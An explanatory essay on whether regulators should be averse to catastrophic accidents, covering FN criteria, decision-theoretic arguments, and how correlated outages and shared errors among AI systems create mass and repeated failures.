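Regulators usually use an FN criterion, which limits the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. An analyst plots F against N as a curve, as the US Reactor Safety Study did in 1975, and the regulator draws a line that the curve should not cross. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold increase. The slope of the line, ignoring its minus sign, determines how much rarer larger accidents must be.

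Suppose a regulator allows an accident with ten deaths once in 1,000 years. An accident ten times as large must then be ten times rarer at slope 1 and a hundred times rarer at slope 2. The limits below apply to hazards that can cause only one size of accident.

| Deaths | Limit at slope 1 | Expected deaths a year | Limit at slope 2 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
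| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

A regulator using a slope of 1 tolerates the same number of expected deaths from accidents of any size, while one using a slope of 2 tolerates fewer expected deaths from larger accidents. Rheinberger and Treich therefore treat a slope above 1 as catastrophe averse and a slope below 1 as catastrophe accepting.

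British and Dutch practice differ. The Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance gives a single point instead of a line: an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. A single point has no slope, so it doesn't show how much rarer an accident with 500 deaths would have to be. The Dutch guide value for industrial sites was a line with slope 2. It allowed accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line was 500 times as strict as the British point, but it was less binding because local authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons. Since January 2024, a new Dutch planning law has put more emphasis on zones around hazardous sites where authorities must consider protection against fire, explosion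 and toxic gas.

A line with slope 2 reflects far more catastrophe aversion than most people showed in the surveys. Participants in Rheinberger's road study would have wanted a slope slightly below 1. This doesn't prove that the Dutch rule went against public opinion, since they were thinking about cars, not chemical plants.

### Why the line can reject the safer plant

In 1997 Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed that judging policies by an FN line amounts to a minimax rule, which depends only on the worst point on the curve. For each number of deaths, the regulator divides the actual frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people by the frequency the line allows. If the highest of these ratios is above 1, the hazard is intolerable.

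Two imaginary plants illustrate the problem. Both must meet the slope 2 limits in the table above. Plant A can have accidents with 10 or 100 deaths, and each kind is slightly rarer than the line allows. Plant B can only have accidents with 100 deaths, but these are slightly more frequent than the line allows.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of 10 deaths | 0.9 in 1,000 | 0 |
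| Yearly chance of 100 deaths | 0.9 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| Highest ratio to the line | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.0099 | 0.0011 |
| Average of d² a year | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The line permits Plant A and forbids Plant B, although Plant A causes nine times as many expected deaths. Catastrophe aversion doesn't justify this result. A planner with the utility function −d² is strongly averse to large accidents and still prefers Plant B, because eliminating all the smaller accidents outweighs the slightly higher chance of 100 deaths.

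A minimax rule can also favour a pointless lottery, one that makes nothing fairer, unlike a coin toss between two people. Suppose one design for a plant has a 1.2 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten people, and another has a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of killing 100. Each exceeds the line by 20 per cent, so the regulator must reject both. But if a coin toss will decide which design to build, then before the toss each accident is half as likely, and the combined curve falls below the line.

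The result also depends on what counts as one site. Two neighbouring plants may each have a 0.6 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 people, which is below the line. If a regulator treats them as a single site, their combined chance is about 1.2 in 100,000 and they fail, although neither has become more dangerous.

Alternatively, the regulator can use the whole distribution of deaths by calculating the average of d^γ, with γ above 1 for catastrophe aversion, and comparing it with a threshold. When γ is 2, this would rank Plant B above Plant A. But the average depends on the probabilities of very large accidents, with which there is little experience. Tim Bedford has argued that the usual method of estimating these probabilities from the observed frequencies of different accident sizes fails for rare events.

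Another alternative adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the death toll to the expected number of deaths. For rare accidents of a single size, this gives nearly the same result as an FN line with slope 2. All three slope 2 limits in the earlier table have a standard deviation of about 0.32 deaths a year, which is so much larger than the expected number that it makes up most of the total. When a plant can have accidents of several sizes, the standard deviation depends on all of them, whereas the FN line tests only the worst point.

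Rheinberger and Treich object that tolerability limits in general lack a good theoretical basis. Regulators who use them typically discard any policy that exceeds the limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. They therefore reject a policy just over the limit, however cheap it is or however many lives it would save.

A better measure of the death toll still could not replace the limit on individual risk, because that limit is the only one of these rules that protects the few people living near a remote plant.

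## Should society be averse to catastrophe?

Most people in the surveys were not averse to catastrophe, while some safety rules reflect strong aversion, but neither fact determines what a planner ought to do. That depends largely on why deaths in one large accident might be worse than the same number of separate deaths. If the reason is that a large accident does more harm to the survivors, a planner can count that harm without taking any special attitude to risk.

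### The case for neutrality

Linnerooth-Bayer quotes the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who concluded that officials should be neutral toward catastrophe because they have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. She also cites the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, who wanted governments to judge safety policies by the number of lives they save.

A planner who does not minimize expected deaths will allow more deaths on average. Suppose a planner can afford one of two measures each year. One would prevent ten separate deaths, and the other would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people, or five expected deaths. A planner with the utility function −d², where d is the number of deaths, chooses the second, because the average of d² is 25,000 for the large accident and 100 for the ten deaths. Over a thousand years, this choice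 would lead to about 5,000 more deaths on average.

People who didn't know which of the two hazards threatened them would also have a reason to object. In a population of a million, the average person's yearly risk of dying is 10 in a million from the hazard that kills people separately and 5 in a million from the large accident. Anyone who cares only about surviving would want the planner to prevent the separate deaths.

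Linnerooth-Bayer reports that many people find catastrophe aversion morally repugnant, because it seems to value lives more when people die together. She thinks this objection applies to an aversion to large death tolls, but less to an aversion to collective fates, which may reflect a wish for people to have some control over their own risks.

She also points out that cost-benefit analysis supports neutrality only under strong assumptions. The people at risk must care about their chance of survival but not how they might die, and their families and friends must be unwilling to pay anything to protect them. Without these assumptions, the policy that saves the most lives may not be the one people would pay most for, so neutrality needs a moral defence as well as an economic one.

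### What large losses destroy

The case for catastrophe aversion starts with cases where two deaths do more than twice as much harm as one, because other people relied on those who died. In Stefánsson's example of a village with two doctors, the death of the second would also leave the villagers without medical care. The US President and Vice President fly separately for a similar reason, since either can run the government if the other dies.

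The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took the idea to a much larger scale in 2007. Rheinberger and Treich quote his example of three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths:

- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die
- an even chance that 400 people die
- the certain death of 200 people

Sunstein would give priority to the first problem. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would be far more than a million times worse for society than losing 200. He also worries that governments would give this problem the lowest priority, because people tend to neglect improbable disasters.

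His ranking is convincing, but it doesn't require risk aversion. A country that lost two-thirds of its people would probably also lose much of its government, medical care and food supply. If the collapse killed another 50 million people, the first problem would have 250 expected deaths instead of 200, so a risk-neutral planner would also deal with it first.

### An attitude to risk or a fuller count of harm?

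A planner can separate the two explanations by including all the indirect harm in the total and then asking whether a wider spread is still worse. Stefánsson notes that for Keeney's definition to cover such effects, "fatalities" may have to mean something as broad as total welfare loss. But once the total includes the villagers' loss of medical care, the example of the two doctors no longer supports catastrophe aversion, because a planner who minimises expected total harm will already try to avoid losing both.

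Counting indirect harm doesn't always produce a concave utility function over deaths, either. Suppose the village has three doctors and needs two. The second death would end the village's medical care, while the first and third would cause no harm beyond the loss of life itself. An even chance of losing one doctor or all three is more catastrophic, in the technical sense, than the certain loss of two. The planner would still prefer it, because it might save the village's medical care.

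The same pattern appears on a larger scale if a region's emergency services collapse once 100 people have died, causing further harm equivalent to 500 deaths. The table compares hazards that each have an expected direct death toll of one.

| Hazard | Expected direct deaths | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 chance of 50 deaths | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths | 1 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 | 1.5 |
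| 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths | 1 | 1.05 |

Every accident large enough to cause the collapse is worse than the smallest accident. Of the three larger accidents, the one with 100 deaths is the worst because it makes the collapse most likely. The hundredth death lowers u(d) by 501 and every other death lowers it by 1, so the function is not concave throughout. The planner would prefer 99 deaths for certain to an even chance of 98 or 100, but would prefer an even chance of 99 or 101 to 100 deaths for certain.

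Further thresholds could make even larger accidents worse per death, but only if the extra harm grew fast enough. In this example, the extra harm at the first threshold is equivalent to five times the number of deaths. For an accident with 10,000 deaths to be at least as bad per death as one at that threshold, the extra harm would have to be equivalent to at least 50,000 deaths. Thresholds like these give little support to an FN line with slope 2, which treats larger accidents as worse per death at every size.

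Dying together can also reduce indirect harm. If everyone in Schelling's family died on the same plane, nobody would be left to grieve. Rheinberger and Treich think the President may reasonably fly with family members but not with the Vice President. A crash that killed the President and one other person would cause two deaths in either case, so no function of the number of deaths can explain both choices. A planner who wants to count indirect harm needs to know who depends on whom.

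### Rare risks to everyone

A neutral planner can be very strict about improbable disasters. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) discusses the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical observations to argue that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which they considered safe. Kent multiplied this limit by the world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

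The figure was an upper limit, and there were theoretical reasons to think the true risk was zero. But on its own, the limit was inadequate reassurance even for a planner with no aversion to catastrophe.

Kent also compared the collider with British rules on nuclear waste, which he took to forbid more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. He concluded that a yearly risk of killing everyone should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵. This number, too, comes from reducing the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths, as a neutral planner would.

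The loss of future generations makes a much larger difference. If ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a hundred years, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. Counting these lives made Kent's limit ten million times as strict. He acknowledged that counting them is controversial, partly because it isn't clear who suffers the loss if future people never exist.

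Kent also defended catastrophe aversion itself, using a weak analogy with the reasons people buy insurance. A person who loses most of their money has to give up things that matter more to them than what they would give up after a small loss. But when two people die, the second doesn't lose more because the first has died. The second death does more harm only if other people depended on them both, and a full count of the harm already includes that.

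### Three definitions of catastrophe

Some people think catastrophes need their own decision rule, which would require a way to identify catastrophes. Keeney's definition doesn't provide one, because it only compares risks with the same expected loss. Stefánsson thinks a more serious limitation is that it relies on exact probabilities, which nobody knows for geo-engineering or artificial intelligence.

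Peterson's *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion* (2002) defines a catastrophe by a threshold. As Stefánsson explains it, an outcome is a catastrophe if its utility is at or below some fixed level. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defined a catastrophe in 2004 as a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with the events before it.

Stefánsson tests the definitions on a train disaster at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. In 2010, 552 people died on Austrian roads, but few would call that a catastrophe. Posner's definition fits this reaction, because road deaths are a steady part of ordinary life. Under the threshold definition, whether road deaths are a catastrophe depends on what counts as one outcome. If a higher speed limit caused 155 extra road deaths over four months, they might together count as a catastrophe, whereas 155 deaths with unrelated causes might not.

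Suddenness is hard to defend as a guide to policy. Linnerooth-Bayer cites an estimate that past asbestos exposure would lead to as many as 67,000 premature deaths a year among US workers. These deaths come slowly and separately, so Posner's definition would probably exclude them, although they may do as much harm as a sudden disaster. A threshold at least concerns the amount of harm, even if its exact position is arbitrary.

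### Peterson's proof

A planner who maximises expected utility gives no special importance to the threshold at which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. An outcome just below it is only slightly worse than one just above it, and a large enough benefit can always compensate for a small enough chance of either. Giving catastrophes priority therefore requires a different rule, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

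Peterson proved that no rule of this kind can meet a set of requirements that seem reasonable for catastrophe-averse decisions. He concluded that planners should give up "rigid" catastrophe aversion, including maximin and some versions of the precautionary principle, and considered a less rigid alternative. Stefánsson adds that the principles in the proof are weaker than those of expected utility theory, so rejecting that theory is not enough to avoid the result.

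Peterson returned to the problem in 2006 with two theorems about the precautionary principle. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, states their premises and proves stronger versions.

The first theorem concerns a rule that prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe and treats options with equal chances as equally good. This rule conflicts with the principle of covariance, which says that making a bad outcome less likely is an improvement if everything else stays the same. Suppose two flood barriers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse that kills 5,000 people. When there is no collapse, ten people usually die with the first barrier but only occasionally with the second, and otherwise nobody dies. Covariance favours the second barrier, but the rule treats them as equally good. Peterson also assumed a complete ranking of the options and a dominance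 principle, but Stewart shows that the contradiction follows without either assumption.

The obvious reply is to break such ties with ordinary considerations. Peterson's second theorem therefore uses a weaker rule, which rules out an option only if its chance of catastrophe is not negligible and is sufficiently higher than the alternative's. This rule conflicts with an "Archimedean" condition, which says that other benefits can sometimes make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. In Stewart's version, one such case is enough for a contradiction.

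Stated this way, the theorem mostly just shows where the disagreement lies. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects to the Archimedean condition because people who give catastrophes priority have no reason to accept it. He is right that they don't contradict themselves, but their position can require them to reject policies that would save many lives. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 900 deaths a year but raise the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The increase adds only a tenth of an expected death a year, yet a planner who considers it sufficient to trigger this priority must reject the vaccine.

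Stefánsson notes that people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A planner could avoid extreme caution by ignoring very small chances of catastrophe, but small chances add up. If a regulator approves a thousand chemicals, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 1,000.

Stewart suggests that a planner weigh costs and benefits first, discarding any option that isn't best under at least one reasonable assessment of the probabilities and values, and then choose cautiously among the rest. Suppose a dam would prevent three deaths a year but could collapse and kill 5,000 people, and engineers can say only that the yearly chance of collapse is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The risk of collapse adds between 0.5 and 5 expected deaths a year, so building the dam is better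 on some estimates and worse on others. The planner could decide against building it as a precaution without accepting an option that is worse on every estimate.

### Ranking kinds of catastrophe

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, by contrast, put avoiding catastrophe first. Their model gives each outcome an ordered list of utilities. The planner maximises the average of the first utility and considers the next only to break a tie. An earlier model by Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches used two utilities, one for catastrophes and one for everything else. The new model adds ethical catastrophes, such as serious discrimination, and lets people decide which kind of catastrophe takes priority.

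One of their examples is whether men who have sex with men should be allowed to donate blood. Tests can't detect HIV for about ten days after infection, so a donation could infect a patient, but excluding these men discriminates against them. Someone who considers infection the worse catastrophe will exclude them however small the risk, while someone who considers discrimination worse will allow them to donate. A third person, who puts both harms on the same scale, will allow donations if the risk of infection is low enough.

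The model can represent Keeney's conflict in the same way. A planner might regard choosing a named person to die and losing a whole group as different kinds of catastrophe. A planner who gives priority to avoiding the first will never choose a named victim to protect the group, while one who gives priority to avoiding the second will choose a victim to remove even a tiny chance that everyone dies. Only a planner who measures both catastrophes on one scale has to decide how much safety from large accidents to give up for equality.

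Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne don't argue for any particular ranking, and their model includes ordinary expected utility as the case where everything is on one scale. The main difficulty with a strict ranking is that exact ties are rare. Almost any large policy slightly changes the chance of the highest-ranked catastrophe, so the planner would hardly ever consider anything else.

### Which kinds of aversion survive?

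A strict priority for avoiding catastrophe is therefore hard to defend, whatever the size of the loss, except as a way to choose between options when comparing their costs and benefits doesn't settle the choice. Peterson's results don't rule out a concave utility function over deaths, because a planner who maximises expected utility still accepts trade-offs. But such a planner needs a reason to count the last death in an accident as worse than the first.

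That reason usually doesn't apply to accidents that a society can absorb. If 100 people die in a country of millions, other people can generally take over their work, and their families would grieve as much if they had died separately. Being neutral about the number of deaths is the better policy in these cases, unless a particular accident would do unusual damage.

Catastrophe aversion is reasonable when a loss could destroy something the survivors can't replace. The size of the loss then matters only relative to what is left. Two deaths can do this in a remote village, while a large city may recover from hundreds. The planner has good reason to avoid crossing the threshold where the loss becomes irreplaceable, but this isn't a reason to avoid every wider spread in the number of deaths beyond it.

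The case is strongest for losses on the scale of a nation or of humanity, even though nobody can calculate the indirect harm precisely. The collapse in Sunstein's first problem would kill 200 people directly. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that the collapse would cause no further harm or further harm equivalent to 2,000 deaths. The expected total is then equivalent to 1,200 deaths, so the planner should count the indirect harm despite being uncertain about its size.

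At this scale, however, a planner can't evaluate each hazard separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if the benefit of preventing each one exceeds its cost. For example, if preventing each of five disasters took a quarter of national income, the country could not afford to prevent them all, and preventing just three would leave only a quarter of its income for everything else.

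## How often do AI systems fail together?

AI services regularly fail for many users at once, and different language models often give the same wrong answer, but there are few data on how often either leads to simultaneous injuries. Keeney's aim of avoiding catastrophes is affected by mass failures, in which one system fails many people at the same time, because they make the total harm more variable. Repeated failures, in which different systems fail the same person, leave that person without an alternative and make individual risks unequal, which conflicts with Keeney's aim of equity.

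Suppose 100 people with a dangerous illness can each consult two AI systems, and a person dies only if both systems fail them. Each system fails 10 per cent of the time. The number of deaths depends on how the two systems' failures are correlated.

| Failures | Individual risk | Expected deaths | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1% each | 1 | Three or fewer, 98% of the time |
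| Mass: each system fails everyone or nobody, independently of the other | 1% each | 1 | 1% chance of 100 |
| Repeated: both systems always fail the same ten people | 100% for ten people, 0 for the rest | 10 | Always ten |
| Mass and repeated: both systems fail everyone together | 10% each | 10 | 10% chance of 100 |

Mass failure doesn't change anyone's individual risk, but it means everyone has the same outcome. With repeated failure, the number of deaths is certain, but it is ten times the number expected under independence because the second system no longer protects anyone. So even a planner who is neutral about catastrophe has a reason to care about repeated failure.

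How unequal the risks are also depends on why the systems fail those ten people in particular. If both systems fail people with an unusual medical history, those people were at greater risk all along. If the cause is something nobody could have predicted, everyone had a 10 per cent risk beforehand, as in a lottery. But training a model is like holding that lottery once, and the model may then fail the same people every time they use it.

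An AI system can fail many people even without an outage. If a model gives the wrong dose for a drug and 1,000 people ask about it over several months, all 1,000 may get the same bad advice. Before anyone knows whether the model has this flaw, these users' risks are correlated, much like those of passengers on one plane.

### Why failures coincide

One reason AI systems fail together is that many products use the same model. On 3 September 2026, a fault at the AI company Anthropic disrupted the coding tool Cursor for over two hours. According to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026), which reproduces Cursor's status notices, the fault affected requests to five Anthropic models. A user who switched from one of these models to another could still have had the same problem.

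Products can also fail together because they share infrastructure, such as data centres and networks. OpenAI (2026) reported that failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted its chatbot ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for outside developers on 23 July. After a partial recovery, the provider's automated defences against malicious traffic caused a second disruption.

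Simultaneous updates are a third cause. In a separate incident, a configuration update caused errors in the same three OpenAI products. OpenAI said the update was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, which interfered with signing in, conversations and image generation.

AI systems are more likely to fail in the same way when they share training data and methods. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a misconception common online can end up in all of them. They may also build on the same base model or use similar methods to correct its answers. A person can then get the same bad advice from two companies whose services run on separate computers.

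However, accurate models can make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which studies the limits on training models whose errors don't coincide, cites earlier work showing that equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about the same person. But if the available evidence points to the wrong answer, any model that follows it will probably be wrong.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

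The fault that affected Cursor was part of a wider disruption in which ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had problems on the same morning. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI said a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, followed by another period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue whose effects ended by 9:16 a.m. Some Grok services had problems for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

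The Memphis outage may have affected more than Grok. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company apologized to other firms that use its computers. Anthropic had arranged in May to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). That arrangement could explain why Claude and Grok failed together, but it wouldn't obviously explain a routing error at OpenAI. Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause.

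If the three services were independent and each were down 1 per cent of the time, all three would be down together for only about half a minute a year, so a simultaneous outage would be surprising. But outages can cluster without a shared fault, for example because companies tend to update their systems during working hours. People who lose one service may also switch to another and overload it.

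This was a mass failure for people who used only Claude, and also a repeated failure for any organisation that kept a second provider in reserve. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status page for its staff and students, first reported the problem with OpenAI and then added that Claude was having trouble too. Anyone at Duke who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning could have found that neither worked properly.

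### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

Shared mistakes are harder to notice than outages because researchers have to compare the models' answers to find them. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that more capable models made more similar choices on tasks with no correct answer. This suggests that capable models have similar preferences, but it doesn't show that they make the same errors.

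*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on facts about the world's writing systems and collected about 3,000 answers from each. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions. If their errors were independent and equally common, each model would have to be wrong almost half the time to produce that many unanimous mistakes.

The mistakes were concentrated in certain features. In 75 of the 172 cases, the models' wrong answer was that a script was used for religion. Errors were also more common for other features that the models' source texts tend to describe in stereotyped ways. The four models therefore seem to share particular errors, so a user who consults all four could easily get the same wrong answer from four separate companies.

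Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared this with the rate expected if each model picked a wrong answer at random.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | By chance |
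|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |

Chance agreement is lower on the second leaderboard because most of its questions have ten possible answers instead of four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm.

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture, and on Hugging Face each was associated with about seven percentage points more agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent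 answers.

How often two models agree when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong. If each model gets 2 per cent of questions wrong, both can be wrong on at most 2 per cent, however similar they are. As models improve, they may share a larger proportion of their errors but both fail the same person less often.

Whether two models give the same wrong answer matters most when one checks the other. Different wrong answers at least show the user that something is wrong, but a shared one looks more reliable after the check. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes that they also made.

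### Shared mistakes or difficult questions?

Some of the agreement may arise because certain questions are difficult for every model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards to investigate this. A common method treats two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ as independent if they are both right or both wrong with probability

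p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each group. Each model's overall accuracy is 70 per cent, so the formula predicts that both will be right or both wrong 58 per cent of the time. The true figure is 66 per cent, even though neither model influences the other and they need not share any components.

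When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, the estimated correlations between models fell sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Their method also allowed for the possibility that models are unusually likely to choose one particular wrong answer.

But the method can hide shared mistakes, because if every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the analysis will classify the affected questions as difficult. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation beyond noise. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

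Jo and colleagues found the same pattern with 40 very similar models that predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can make any pattern of answers look independent. They concluded that they could not tell whether the models on Helm were really independent or so alike that the analysis missed their similarity.

This uncertainty matters less to the person whom the models fail than to someone trying to find out whether shared components cause the errors. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong 1 per cent of the time on an easy question and 25 per cent on a hard one. If the questions are medical cases, patients with hard cases face a much higher risk, even though the errors are independent once we allow for difficulty. A planner who wants equal individual risks can't ignore that difference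 just because difficulty explains it.

### People whom every system rejects

Research on repeated failure has mostly studied hiring. Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. An obvious danger is that one shock could affect them all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

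In their model, firms compete for the same candidates and can rank them with a shared algorithm or with their own evaluators. The firms may hire worse people when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any single evaluator, because the second firm to choose relies on the same flawed list as the first. For example, suppose two firms each gain 10 from a hire if both use their own evaluators. If only one switches to the algorithm, it gains 11 and the other gains 8. If both switch, each gains 9. Each firm therefore does better by switching whatever the other does, but both gain less than if neither had switched.

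In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. If three systems each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If the actual figure is ten in 1,000, shared errors have made rejection by all three ten times as common.

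In tests, systems that shared training data failed the same people more often, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for social groups. An audit that compares only the average treatment of groups could therefore miss much of it. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

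Kim and colleagues later simulated a job market with real CVs and language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20 per cent. If all the firms had used the same ranking, it would have been 75 per cent. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but it still left many more people without an interview than independent decisions would have. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom the firms were right to reject.

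Counting interviews can also exaggerate the problem, because a firm that loses its first choice usually hires someone else. In another of their simulations, 60 people competed for 30 jobs, so 30 people went without a job whichever method the firms used. If firms rank applicants at random, everyone has a one-half chance of getting a job. If all firms use the same ranking, the 30 people at the bottom are certain not to get one, so the individual risks are as unequal as possible, as with the named victim.

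The simulation also showed an advantage of monoculture. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. For everyone else, applying for more jobs helped less. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to be hired when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

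Two more recent papers give less reason to worry about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it raises the risk of exclusion from every opportunity, although Raghavan and a co-author proposed the 2021 model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But a market with high overall welfare can still leave the same people without work each time, so this finding doesn't remove the concern about equal risks.

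### From wrong answers to injuries

These figures don't measure how often people are harmed. A wrong answer does harm only if someone asks the question, acts on the answer and doesn't discover the mistake in time. Test designers choose questions to distinguish good models from bad ones, not to match what people ask when their health or savings are at stake. For example, two models could make many of the same mistakes about history but never endanger the same patient.

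Most of the measurements also compare models in pairs. Correlations between pairs don't determine the chance that all the models fail together, just as they don't determine the chance that a hundred people all die. The test on writing systems is more informative about this chance because it counted unanimous errors, but it covered only four models and one narrow subject.

Outage notices record when a service failed, but not what its users were doing or whether anyone was harmed. Estimating the risk of mass injury would require records of who relied on each system, what they used it for and what alternatives they had.

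Financial authorities have nevertheless warned about many firms relying on the same models. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, said that shared AI models and data sources could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike, which could worsen a market crisis. It was also concerned about dependence on a few suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in 2025 that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. In finance, such errors can reinforce one another, because firms that all sell at once drive down prices and cause losses for others. Neither body estimated how likely these outcomes were.

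## What does the trade-off imply for deploying AI systems?

Giving everyone the same AI system can make individual risks more equal but mass accidents more likely. Dividing people between two systems makes it less likely that everyone is harmed at once, and a planner who assigns the systems at random can keep individual risks equal. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how good the second system is and whether it has the same faults as the first.

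### One navigation system in every car

Bernard and colleagues illustrate the problem in a footnote about car navigation. A better navigation system would make up for differences in driving skill and car safety, so drivers' accident risks would become more equal. But a software bug might crash the system in every car on the same date, so the risks would also become more dependent on one another. The numerical examples that follow are illustrations, not results from any paper.

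Suppose that 500 drivers each have an independent 3 per cent risk of a fatal accident and another 500 each have an independent 1 per cent risk. A new navigation system lowers everyone's ordinary risk to 1 per cent but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bug that kills all 1,000. Everyone's risk is now about 1.1 per cent, and expected deaths fall from 20 to 11. Yet a planner with the utility function −d², where d is the number of deaths, would reject the system, because the average of d² rises from about 420 to about 1,110. This planner would accept it only if the chance of the bug were below about 3 in 10,000.

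A milder version of this failure happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu were affected, and many stopped in the middle of the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). GDN Online reported that nobody was hurt, although some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. One passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times to get through, according to Ifeng's *Baidu's Apollo Go reportedly resumes service in Wuhan* (2026). A company that can quickly rescue one stranded passenger may be unable to do the same for a hundred at once, so a mass failure can do more harm per person than an isolated one.

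Cars that share a fault can fail separately rather than all at once. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to fix their software after cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The failures were presumably separate because the fault mattered only when a car came to a construction zone.

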